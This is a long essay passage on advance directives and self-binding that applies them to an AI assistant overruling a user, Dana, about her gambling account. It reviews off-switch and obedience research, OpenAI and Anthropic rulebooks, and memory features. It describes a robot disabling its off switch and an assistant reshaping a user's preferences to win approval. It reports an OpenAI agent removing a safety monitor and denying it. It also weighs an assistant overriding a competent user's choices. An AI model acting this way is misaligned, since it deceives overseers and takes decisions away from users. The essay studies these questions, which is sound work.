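Philosophers disagree about Margo, and so do people who imagine being in her place. *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?* (Sehgal et al., 1992) asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want dialysis to continue if they developed advanced Alzheimer's, and how much leeway doctors and surrogates should have to override that answer if doing so would be in the patient's best interests. Thirty-nine percent would allow no leeway, 19 percent a little, 11 percent a lot, and 31 percent complete leeway. Any single rule would therefore go against what many of these patients wanted.

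In *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues tested whether people judge their own case differently from other people's. They analyzed the answers of 1,445 Americans aged about 18 to 50. Each read about a patient who states a preference about treatment, develops Alzheimer's many years later, gets a fatal but treatable illness, and then states the opposite preference. The patient was the participant, a close friend or a stranger. The table shows how many participants would follow the later preference.

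| What the patient wanted | Oneself | Friend | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment earlier, treatment now | 59% | 77% | 78% |
| Treatment earlier, no treatment now | 54% | 63% | 64% |

Most people sided with the later self in every version, which goes against the usual legal rule. But they were noticeably more willing to hold themselves to an earlier decision than to hold someone else to one. They were also less likely to think their own "true self" would survive dementia. When the person with dementia now wanted treatment, 75 percent of those who read about a stranger thought the true self had survived, compared with 51 percent of those who imagined themselves in that position.

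This suggests that a kind surrogate may give in to a patient more readily than the patient would have wished, but it doesn't show who is right. People imagining their own dementia know their present values well, but they may find it hard to take seriously a future self who doesn't share them. Also, the patient in the story was always happy when she wanted treatment and depressed when she refused it, and there was no mention of a signed document, which might have given her earlier preference more weight.

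### Agreeing in advance to be overruled

Dementia usually gets worse, so a patient like Margo will never be able to review what others did in her name. People with bipolar disorder often can, because they may recover from a severe episode and then decide what should happen in the next one. Some want a self-binding directive, which tells clinicians to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse.

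In 2017 a British charity for people with bipolar disorder sent a survey to its mailing list of about 20,000. The survey asked whether it was a good idea for someone's care plan to apply even if she no longer agreed with it during an episode. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports that 77 percent of the 932 respondents with the condition said it definitely or probably was.

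Gergel and colleagues then analyzed the reasons 565 of them gave. Among the 463 who supported the idea, 89 percent said that illness distorted their thinking. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Among the 65 who opposed it, 40 percent said that their thinking when unwell could still be valid, and about half had concerns about drafting the directives or putting them into practice.

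Many of these people knew what they were agreeing to, since about a third of the 565 had been detained for treatment. Supporters were somewhat more likely than opponents to have been detained. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier report on the same survey, also found that people interested in self-binding tended to have more trust in mental health services. But only 5.6 percent of the people on the mailing list, including carers, completed a questionnaire. The question also began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. So the survey shows that a good many people want this option, but it doesn't reliably show how many.

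Some legal systems let an earlier self overrule a later one. Under Ontario's Substitute Decisions Act of 1992, a person can give someone she trusts the power to take her to a hospital by force if she becomes incapable. An assessor has to confirm, within 30 days of her signing, that she was capable and understood what she was giving up. She can cancel the arrangement later only if an assessor has found her capable within the previous 30 days, so that she can't cancel it during the kind of episode it was meant for.

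Washington State lets people choose in advance whether they can revoke a mental health directive while incapacitated. Someone who gives up that right can agree to as many as 14 days of hospital treatment. If she then refuses admission, clinicians must establish that she lacks capacity before relying on the directive. In the Netherlands, a judge must authorize compulsory treatment based on a self-binding directive.

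These laws let the person change her mind, but only while she is well. They also require someone other than the person who wants to overrule her to check whether she is well, which protects her from a relative or doctor who finds her refusals inconvenient.

The checks also create a difficulty. People who write these directives often want help early, before an episode has wrecked their finances or their marriage, and at that stage they may still be competent. Gergel and colleagues describe this as the main concern about self-binding directives. Clinicians who wait until a patient has clearly lost capacity may be too late to prevent the harm she feared, but if they act sooner, they may be overruling a competent adult. Some critics reject the whole approach, including the United Nations committee on disability rights, which has called for an end to involuntary treatment.

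### What Dana has signed

Dana's position in June is like Eve's. Dana is competent, so her new decision replaces her old one, however sincere the old one was. The arguments for honoring Margo's directive don't apply to Dana, because they all depend on Margo having lost the ability to decide. Under English law, a refusal is no longer valid if the person withdrew it while she had capacity, and she doesn't need a good reason. Dana withdrew her January request when she asked for the account back.

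The January message is still better evidence for the assistant than a pattern in her spending would be, because it was explicit and she wrote it herself. But it is too vague to serve as a directive, since it doesn't cover a change of mind. Five official bodies couldn't agree on what Mrs. Cornel's directive meant, even though it was far more detailed.

The better Dana the assistant infers from her records has even less authority. She has never decided anything, so there is no earlier decision to respect. The assistant might be right about what Dana would have signed, but the law on advance refusals protects decisions that people actually made. When no such decision exists, English doctors weigh the patient's past wishes and values, and they do that only because the patient can't decide for herself.

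Dana could give the assistant real authority by writing a self-binding directive. In a similar example from Carter, an alcoholic gives his partner the key to his wine cooler and tells her not to return it even if he asks. Carter thinks the man's later craving may not be an authentic preference, since he would probably disown it once it passed. But she adds that if he truly rejects his plan to quit, quitting isn't yet a settled part of who he is. When he asks for the key, his partner can't always tell whether he has rejected the plan or is having a passing craving, but she would find out more by waiting until the next day.

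Dana might therefore write, "If I ask after midnight to bet money I need for rent, wait until noon." The assistant could apply this by looking at the clock and her bank balance, without diagnosing a craving or judging whether she was competent. At noon it would ask her again and do what she said. She could cancel the directive any afternoon, with immediate effect, but not at two in the morning.

This would overrule a competent person for up to twelve hours, something the medical directives mostly avoid. The justification is that she agreed to it in advance, in terms she understood, and that it takes the decision away from her only temporarily. The British self-exclusion code already binds gamblers to their choice for at least six months. A directive that said "never let me bet again, whatever I say" would be much harder to defend, because she could never act on a real change of mind.

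The assistant would need safeguards of its own. Dana might write the directive in a panic after a heavy loss, so the assistant should ask her to confirm it a week later, when she is calm. It shouldn't press her to sign, because the directive would give it power over her. It should also ask how strictly she wants to be held to what she wrote, because Sehgal's patients differed widely on that. If there is any dispute about whether the directive applies, the assistant shouldn't settle it alone. Dana could authorize her sister to release the money early.

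If she hasn't signed the directive and asks for the rent money at two in the morning, the assistant can't assume she would have signed and act as if she had. It could still offer her the directive the next day.

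## The cost of obeying a bad veto and of overriding a good one

If Dana has signed nothing and insists on having the account back, her assistant can make two mistakes. It can obey a bad veto by reopening the account, and she loses money she needed. Or it can override a good veto by keeping the account closed when she would only have placed a few small bets and enjoyed them. Computer scientists have modeled this choice mathematically, mostly to work out when a machine built to help someone should let that person stop it.

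### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot whose only goal is to do what is best for its owner, but which doesn't know whether an action it is considering would be good for her. The robot can act at once and keep her from interfering, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

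Dana's assistant has similar options. It can keep the account closed whatever she says, reopen it without discussion, or let her decide after telling her that it would rather keep the account closed.

Let U be how much better off the owner is if the robot acts than if it switches off. U is negative if the action would harm her, and switching off counts as zero. A robot that doesn't consult her can act, which gives her E[U] on average, or switch off, which gives her 0. An owner with perfect judgment would let the robot act whenever U is positive and stop it otherwise, so waiting gives her the larger of U and 0. That is never less than U and never less than 0, so the averages follow the same pattern:

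E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

If the owner never makes mistakes, waiting for her decision is strictly better than acting immediately when the action could either help or harm her. This is true even if the robot is 99 percent sure of its plan, because she would stop it only in the other 1 percent of cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result that free information can't leave someone worse off on average if they use it well.

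But if the robot is certain about U, it gains nothing by waiting, and if there is any chance that the owner will make a mistake, waiting is the worse choice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a version in which the robot estimates the owner's preferences from what she communicates. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

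Making the machine less sure of everything doesn't solve the problem by itself. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence justified had more reason to wait, but was less useful to its owner. Its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. An assistant that doubted every inference about Dana would let her decide everything, but it might also not remind her that her rent was due.

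The game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the owner's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. Dana's assistant has other sources, including her bank records, so the basic result doesn't guarantee that it would leave the decision to her.

### When the person makes mistakes

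Nobody's judgment is perfect, and some people's is very poor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it already has a clear idea of what to do, and a toddler could hardly tell whether the car was driving badly.

For milder cases, they imagine an owner who usually chooses well when a lot is at stake and makes most of her mistakes when little is. She lets the robot act with probability

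π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how erratic she is. If β is close to zero she is almost always right, and if it is very large she might as well toss a coin. Suppose the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Then the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is how quickly she becomes more willing to let the robot act as the action gets better for her, and Pr(C) is the chance that she goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot expects to gain because her decision depends on how good the action is for her. The second is what it would expect to lose if her decision were unrelated to that. So the robot should wait if it is unsure and her choices are informative, and be less willing to wait the more confident it is.

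The assumption that serious mistakes are rare fits many ordinary decisions but may not fit gambling. Dana might be most determined to have the account back on the nights when she has the most to lose. If people are on average more willing to accept a plan the worse it is for them, the first term becomes negative, and the robot shouldn't wait, no matter how uncertain it is.

### What Dana's veto is worth

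Suppose that keeping the account closed would be worth +10 to Dana with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and that reopening it counts as zero. The assistant can't tell which case it is in. If it keeps the account closed and gives her no veto, she gets on average

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

If she has a veto and uses it perfectly, she leaves the account closed when that is good for her and reopens it otherwise. This is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The difference of 6 is the expected harm her veto prevents.

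Now suppose she makes mistakes. Let p be the probability that she lets a good decision to keep the account closed stand, and q the probability that she lets a bad one stand. The veto is then worth

7p − 6q.

If q is 0.1, the veto is better than no veto when 7p − 0.6 is greater than 1, so p must be above about 0.23. Dana could therefore reject three out of four of the assistant's good decisions and still be better off with a veto, as long as she rejected nine out of ten of the bad ones.

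The veto is harder to justify than this suggests, because p and q are likely to rise and fall together. Someone who catches nearly all the bad decisions may do so by rejecting nearly everything. If Dana has a strong craving and says "open it" nine times out of ten regardless, then p and q are both 0.1 and the veto is worth only 0.1. If she tosses a coin, it is worth 0.5, still less than 1. But she only has to do slightly better than a coin toss for the veto to be worth more than 1. If p is 0.55 and q is 0.40, it is worth 1.45.

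The result also depends heavily on the assistant's confidence. Suppose the probability that keeping the account closed is good for her is 0.9, as it might be when she wants to bet the rent. Keeping it closed without a veto is then worth 7, and with q still at 0.1, she would need a p of more than 0.8 to do better with a veto. But if the assistant believes the probability is 0.7 and it is really 0.6, keeping the account closed without a veto leaves her 2 worse off on average. With a p of 0.5 and a q of 0.1, the veto would be worth 2.2.

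So far, the calculation treats being overruled as harmless in itself. Suppose instead that it costs Dana an amount c whenever the assistant keeps the account closed over her objection. She objects with probability 1 − 0.7p − 0.3q, so having no veto is now worth

1 − c(1 − 0.7p − 0.3q).

For any c below 10, the veto is better when

p > [1 − c + (6 + 0.3c)q] / (7 − 0.7c).

The table shows how high p has to be, first if she rarely lets a bad decision stand and then if she does so half the time.

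| Cost of being overruled (c) | Threshold for p if q = 0.1 | Threshold for p if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | None: the veto is always better | 0.41 |
| 4 | None: the veto is always better | 0.14 |

Even a small cost makes a large difference here because the assistant expects to do little good by refusing her. A small cost matters much less when the stakes are high. If the +10 and −20 were +100 and −200, a cost of 2 would lower the threshold in the first column only from 0.23 to about 0.20. Groll would object to putting any number on c.

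Letting people overrule a system can also make them more willing to use it. *Putting a human in the loop* reports an experiment in which participants chose between recommendations from a person and from an algorithm, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. They chose the algorithm two thirds of the time, and that share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust the recommendation afterwards. The adjustments made the final decisions less accurate. That loss of accuracy might be worth accepting with Dana, because an assistant can't help her if she has stopped consulting it.

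### When the assistant has the wrong picture of her

The assistant estimates all these probabilities and values itself. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when such estimates rest on a mistaken model of the person. In the paper, a robot receives a series of orders. It can obey them, or it can use them to estimate what the person wants and do whatever best fits that estimate.

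If a person sometimes gives bad orders and a robot's model of her is right, the best possible robot provably does better on average than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns more about her, it disobeys more, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. The more erratic she is, the more it can eventually gain by using its own judgment, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

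Milli and colleagues then ran simulations in which the person cared about ten features of each action, but the robot's model included too few or too many. When the model left out some of the ten, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model included extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed.

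An assistant that judges Dana's evenings by money and sleep might leave out the friends she watches the races with. It would then be confident that her requests were lapses because it had overlooked a reason for them. A current assistant knows far more about people in general than these simulated robots did, but that knowledge doesn't include Dana's friends. When it can't explain a request, it should probably take that as a sign that its model is missing something before concluding that the request is a mistake.

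Milli and colleagues turn this idea into a test. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and for each one works out what it would have done if that order were its only evidence. A robot with an adequate model should nearly always make sense of a single order, so if it would often have done something else, it should keep obeying. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience until then.

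### Experiments on serving ideal preferences

The values of +10 and −20 are invented, but researchers have tested whether people are better off when a system serves what they would ideally want. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train models that predicted both kinds of preference from a person's reactions to other articles. The model of actual preferences might suggest a story about a paternity scandal, and the model of ideal preferences might suggest an article with personal finance tips.

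The main experiment had 6,488 new participants. Khambatta and colleagues compared recommendations based on people's actual preferences with those based on their ideal preferences, among the 2,504 participants for whom the two differed. Participants could accept the recommended article or have one picked at random from a set of ten. When the recommendation followed their actual preferences, 52 percent accepted it, compared with 40 percent when it followed their ideal ones. They also enjoyed the articles more when these followed their actual preferences. But those who got articles based on their ideal preferences felt more strongly that reading had made them better off (3.91 compared with 3.20 on a seven-point scale) and were willing to pay about a fifth more for the service.

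Khambatta and colleagues had everyone read the recommended article, including those who had turned it down, and found no sign that the benefits depended on whether people had chosen it. This is awkward for defenders of a veto, because participants don't seem to have been more likely to refuse the ideal recommendation when it would do them less good. But they were refusing a single news article, and they rated it immediately after reading it. The "ideal" preferences also came from asking people what they would ideally want to read, which is much less ambitious than imagining a wiser version of them.

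People can also enforce their ideal preferences themselves. In the experiment reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. Some of them could also use it to set daily time limits on other apps, and any change took effect the next day. Over 12 weeks, this group spent 22 fewer minutes a day on social media and similar apps, a fall of 16 percent. Nobody paid them to set limits, but in the final weeks 78 percent still had limits strict enough to restrict their usual use. Only about 4 percent used an option to turn the limits off permanently.

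This is good evidence that many people want help resisting temptation and will keep it when they are free to give it up, but weaker evidence that the help makes them happier. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that the limits reduced signs of addiction but raised overall well-being by only 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. It also cites a 2025 study in which people deactivated Facebook or Instagram for an extra five weeks and a related measure rose by about 0.05. The interviews that Popowski and colleagues tested in 2026 improved people's feeds, but participants judged the feeds, not how their lives were going.

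Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes to daily phone use for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent said they already used their phones the right amount. A company that imposed the average person's limit on everybody would overrule many people who had no self-control problem.

John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that voluntary limits can also leave people worse off when they misjudge their self-control, and presents evidence that such people often choose the wrong commitment. Participants in the phone experiment also slightly underestimated how much they would use their phones. So Dana may be right that she needs a limit but still pick one too weak to stop her or too strict to live with.

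Allcott and colleagues also used the app to test different kinds of veto. When people reached their limit, some could extend it at once, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. The researchers are still studying how these versions compare. They reason that if temptation fades quickly, a short wait lets people think more clearly and still have the final say.

Dana's calculation can also include the wait. Suppose p and q are both 0.1 at two in the morning, so letting her decide then is worth 0.1. If p rises to 0.6 by breakfast and q stays the same, letting her decide at breakfast is worth 3.6, minus any loss to her from waiting. That is better than letting her decide at once if the loss is less than 3.5, and better than refusing her altogether if it is less than 2.6. Waiting would be pointless if she felt just as strongly in the morning.

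These experiments suggest that people often benefit a little from help with goals they have set themselves, and that many will accept it voluntarily. None of them tested an assistant that kept refusing someone's considered request about their own money.

### Earning approval by changing the person

The calculation assumes that Dana's good stays the same whatever the assistant does. But her assistant talks to her every day and may change what she wants. Suppose its developer judges it by whether she approves in August. In the 30 percent of cases where a closed account is bad for her, the assistant could spend the summer talking her round, so that she would score the result +10 instead of −20. If it succeeds in a fraction s of those cases, the average score in August is

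7 + 0.3 × [10s − 20(1 − s)] = 1 + 9s.

This is greater than 7 when s is above two thirds. The assistant would then appear to do better than a perfect veto, although by Dana's standards in June its decision would still be worth only 1. It could also leave her veto in place and persuade her never to use it. Then p and q would both be 1, and her veto would be worth 7 − 6 = 1, the same as having none.

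*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives an example much like Dana's. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that and order fast food. If a developer had trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her worries about her health, since that pleases her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice would end up content, though her earlier self might be horrified.

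The paper shows how such influence can raise an AI's score even when the score counts the person's feelings at every moment. In its example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. The first time scores −100 by his original preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later time scores +100 by his new ones. Over three or more steps, the highest-scoring plan is to keep showing him the theories. The paper also suggests that training chatbots on people's ratings can similarly reward flattery and persuasion, because people give the ratings after the chatbot has had a chance to influence them.

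Counting only what the person wanted at the start also has problems. The paper uses a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate it once he became one. An AI that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. The paper compares eight possible goals for an AI and finds a flaw in each. The table applies six of these goals to Dana.

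| Whose preferences count | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Dana's at the start | The assistant holds her to January's view even if she really changes her mind |
| Dana's at each moment | It makes her easier to please |
| Dana's at the end | It uses any influence that ends in approval |
| Those she would have developed without the assistant | It gives up on helping her improve on them |
| An idealized Dana's | Someone has to choose which idealized Dana counts |
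| All those she might come to have | It may never be allowed to do anything |

The last and most cautious of these rules lets the assistant act only if the result is at least as good as inaction by the standards of every Dana she might become. But it isn't clear what inaction would be in June. It could mean ignoring her request for the account, which stays closed as she wanted in January, or it could mean continuing to do as she asks, which gives her what she wants in June. So even this rule requires someone to decide in advance which Dana the assistant sides with when it does nothing.

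### When to ask her

Kanwal and Tran respond by accepting that AI will change people's preferences and trying to limit how. One of their limits is "reflective endorsement", which, unlike agreeing to a proposal beforehand, concerns how satisfied a person is afterwards. They write τ for everything that has happened, θ for the person's preferences at the time T when someone asks her, and D for how dissatisfied she then is with what happened. The system's conduct is acceptable only if

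D(τ; θ at time T) ≤ ε,

where ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will allow.

The result depends on the choice of T, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge. Suppose Dana would rate her dissatisfaction with the closed account at 6 out of 10 in July, 2 in August and 7 in December, and the limit is 4. The assistant passes if someone asks her in August and fails if they ask in July or December. She might be happy in August because she has just paid for a holiday, and unhappy in December because her friends are going to the races without her. Kanwal and Tran mention averaging over a period as an alternative, but an assistant that has steadily worn her down would also pass that test.

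They therefore add a separate limit on influence. It compares how a person's preferences develop with the system to how they would have developed under some baseline, and caps both the total difference and the speed of change. This could stop an assistant from reshaping Dana's preferences over a summer. But Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for problems such as addiction, where going without intervention may itself be harmful. If Dana is a compulsive gambler, a strict cap might rule out the help she needs. Kanwal and Tran also leave open how to measure preferences, dissatisfaction or influence, so a developer would have to make many further choices before applying these limits.

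They also suggest that when a system is unsure what someone wants, it should protect her ability to shape her own future. This suggestion fits a veto better. An account that Dana can open or close whenever she likes protects that ability better than one the assistant controls.

A developer could make later approval more trustworthy by letting Dana choose the dates in June, asking her on all of them, and keeping a record of what she said before the assistant tried to persuade her. It could also measure how much the assistant's remarks change people by comparing volunteers who receive them with volunteers who don't.

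## What users of AI assistants can see, change and refuse

Dana could try all four kinds of veto on a current AI assistant. She could insist on a single action, tell it to drop an inference about her, forbid a method of working out what she wants, or tell it to stop idealizing her altogether. Whether each veto works depends on the settings available to her and the rules the company trains the assistant to follow. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish such rules.

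### OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec, gives every instruction a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level.

| Level | Who sets it | Can Dana change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI | No |
| System | OpenAI, for a particular product or group of users | No |
| Developer | The company whose app she is using | No |
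| User | Dana, or OpenAI's defaults if she hasn't said anything | Yes, by saying so |
| Guideline | OpenAI's weaker defaults | Yes, and her history can change them without her saying so |

When two instructions are at the same level, the later one replaces the earlier. Dana's June request therefore overrides her January message, much as it would under the English law on advance refusals. If the model can't tell whether a user has changed the subject, it should lean toward treating what she said earlier as still relevant, taking into account how much time has passed. That gives it little reason to follow the January message, since "reopen my account" comes five months later and plainly contradicts it.

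The difference between the bottom two levels limits what the model may infer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can change things like tone implicitly, but can change defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity only through an explicit instruction. An assistant may therefore infer from Dana's history that she likes short answers, but not that she would like to hear her luck is about to turn.

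The developer level could be a problem for Dana. Suppose a bookmaker builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model and instructs it to mention new offers. That instruction has more authority than Dana's request to stop, and she may not know it exists. OpenAI gives developers this latitude partly because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose business to competitors. Competition is a weak safeguard for someone who keeps going back to a bookmaker because of a craving. OpenAI also promises not to allow its models to be used for manipulation, which might rule out the worst cases.

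In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that more capable models need to understand what people intend and value, beyond the specific instructions they receive. This could allow models to idealize people's preferences, but the company sets a firm limit. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides" what someone "really" wants puts its own judgment in place of theirs.

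The model should still consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences, or a chance to think more carefully. In OpenAI's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help her think about it, but it shouldn't treat a prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Berlin objected in much the same way to rulers who claimed to act for people's "real" selves. Of the four positions on Dana's veto, this is closest to letting an assistant idealize her preferences only as far as she agrees.

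One example in the new version resembles Dana's case. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the August and October versions, describes a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants it to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts both placing the order and flatly refusing as violations, the first because it ignores the earlier request and the second because it reads too much into that request. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little before deciding.

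By the same reasoning, Dana's assistant should ask her once in June whether she means it, and reopen the account if she says yes. This rule is reasonable, but it differs slightly from the rule of endorsement, under which her original request would stand if she didn't answer. Here, the account stays closed if she doesn't answer. That makes little difference while she is at the keyboard, but it could matter if she had sent the request and gone out.

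The example is less useful to someone who wants to bind herself, because a person acting on impulse can easily type "yes, it's deliberate". Dana's directive to wait until noon before releasing the rent money is much more precise than a request not to be allowed sweets on impulse, so the model might follow it as her standing instruction. But the model might also treat what she types at two in the morning as a later instruction that replaces the directive. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have too many considerations supporting the same answer, so they don't teach anyone what to do in difficult cases. The lava cake may be one of these, because either mistake by the model would do little harm.

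OpenAI applies a similar rule to learning. If a request conflicts with a user's stated wish to learn a skill, the model should briefly explain the tradeoff, without lecturing, and let the user choose between having the work done for them and doing it together. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* gives an older example of the same attitude, in which a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without first making the user justify the business.

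OpenAI is stricter about emotional reliance. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 version added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages behavior that could isolate people or make them emotionally dependent on the model. OpenAI put the section at root level, so users can't waive it. A lonely man who wants an assistant that encourages him to depend on it can't get one by asking. If OpenAI refuses him for his own good, Groll would object that the decision was his, but that objection doesn't apply if OpenAI refuses because it doesn't want its product to isolate people. The 2026 version also encourages contact with other people where this fits the user's goals.

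The 2026 version adds another root-level rule requiring the model to cooperate with authorized people who want to monitor, correct or stop it. The model's own judgment doesn't outrank their legitimate decisions, even when it is confident. This nearly gives OpenAI the veto over its model that Dana wants over the model's view of her. Dana's veto is less protected because it comes from user-level instructions, which a developer can override.

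### Claude's constitution

Anthropic calls its document a constitution. The company's announcement of the January 2026 version, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), describes the document as a crucial part of training. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI mostly writes rules of action, while Anthropic puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should consider a person's deeper goals and unstated standards as well as the immediate request, read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and give weight to users' long-term flourishing. Its test for acceptable reliance is an idealized preference: whether the person would endorse the reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and then Claude should simply supply it. The answer may be different if they have said they want to improve, or if Claude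 can reasonably infer that relying on Claude isn't in their interest.

The first of these conditions fits the programmer in Yang's study who asked not to be given complete code and was glad when the assistant held him to it. The second gives Claude more discretion. Claude could start teaching a user who has never mentioned wanting to learn, based on what it has inferred. She can presumably tell it to stop, but only once she recognizes what it is doing.

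Anthropic also tells Claude to respect people's decisions about matters within their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then fix it the way the user asked. When someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. Betting is legal where Dana lives, and she is mostly risking her own money, so Claude should probably say what worries it and then reopen the account. But because Claude is told only to "generally" favor autonomy, it still has to decide whether her case is an exception, so Dana has a strong presumption in her favor but not a veto.

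Two other parts of the constitution would help Dana use whatever power she has. When Claude declines to do something, Anthropic wants it to say so rather than deliberately give a worse result and present it as its best. Dana can then go elsewhere. Anthropic also suggests that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. An assistant that proposed a film on Dana's usual betting evening would fail this test if it wasn't comfortable telling her why.

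In June, the two rulebooks would lead to much the same conversation, but she could predict it more easily with OpenAI's model, because its ranking normally puts her latest instruction above her earlier one. With Claude, she would have to trust its judgment about how much her welfare counts. But a model that relies on judgment may do better with a case nobody wrote an example for, such as the rent.

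### Do the models follow their rules?

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs may fall short of the constitution. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully match the Model Spec, partly because training can lag behind a new version of the spec or accidentally teach the wrong behavior. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then do something unexpected in a new situation.

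*SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, concluded that significant gaps remained. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the week before OpenAI published the latest revision of its rules, it disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. That is far more serious than mishandling a lava cake, but it suggests that a written rule about the cake doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

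Yang's results are more directly relevant, though they predate the revision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider before it would write the text. OpenAI now also recommends asking a question, but one the user can answer in a word. The executive's emails also affected an employee, so Claude may have been protecting that employee. A rule about respecting users' choices over their own lives wouldn't forbid this.

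OpenAI has released test scenarios for checking whether its models follow the Model Spec, and reports that compliance has improved over time. The public can also comment on the rules, and Constantin notes that OpenAI is asking where people disagree with the balance it has struck. These comments might change the rules for everyone, but they don't let Dana refuse a rule for herself.

### Memory, instructions and personality

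OpenAI notes that the Model Spec describes the model, not the whole product. The product also includes features such as memory and custom instructions, which Dana can use herself to change the assistant's picture of her.

In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations as well as a list of saved notes. Users could read and delete the notes and switch off either source, but they had no comparable list of what ChatGPT had gathered from old conversations. OpenAI advised users who wanted to remove something completely to delete both the note and the chat where they had mentioned it. If Dana deletes a note that reads "trying to stop betting" but keeps the January conversation it came from, ChatGPT could draw the same conclusion again.

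When Anthropic extended memory to Claude's individual subscribers later that year, it let them read and edit a summary of what Claude had learned. It also gave each project a separate memory, so Dana could use separate projects to keep remarks she made while doing her accounts out of her holiday planning. This gives her a partial veto over the method, because she can decide which conversations Claude may combine. Within a project, though, she can't let Claude use her words for one purpose and forbid it to use them for another.

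Google's Gemini began to refer to past chats by default in August 2025, and users could turn this off. In January 2026 Google also let people connect their email, photos and other data. Google warned in its announcement that hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course might lead Gemini to infer that he loves golf, when he is only there because he loves his son. It said the user could correct this by telling Gemini, "I don't like golf."

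If Gemini infers from a man's photos that he likes golf, he can very easily veto that inference, but he first has to find out about it. He might do so when Gemini suggests a golfing holiday. He would be far less likely to notice if Gemini had inferred from the same photos that he was lonely and had started to treat him with a little more concern.

OpenAI's new rules on memory could help with this. Under them, the model should carry forward preferences and corrections so that people don't have to repeat them, but keep what they said separate from what it inferred. That would help Dana tell a statement she can confirm or take back, such as "You told me you wanted to stop," from a guess about her feelings, such as "you seem to regret betting." The model also shouldn't make unsupported statements about what it has stored, deleted or forgotten. If it can't tell whether it has forgotten the January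 message, it should say so.

Custom instructions let her say how she wants every conversation to go. "Don't bring up betting unless I ask" would probably work well because a model can follow it without interpreting her preferences, but "Do what I would want" would encourage the model to idealize them, which she is trying to prevent.

Personality settings give users much less control. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose a base style and tone and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. These settings change how an assistant disagrees with someone but may not affect whether it disagrees. Dana could choose the least warm style and still get an assistant that concludes she shouldn't bet.

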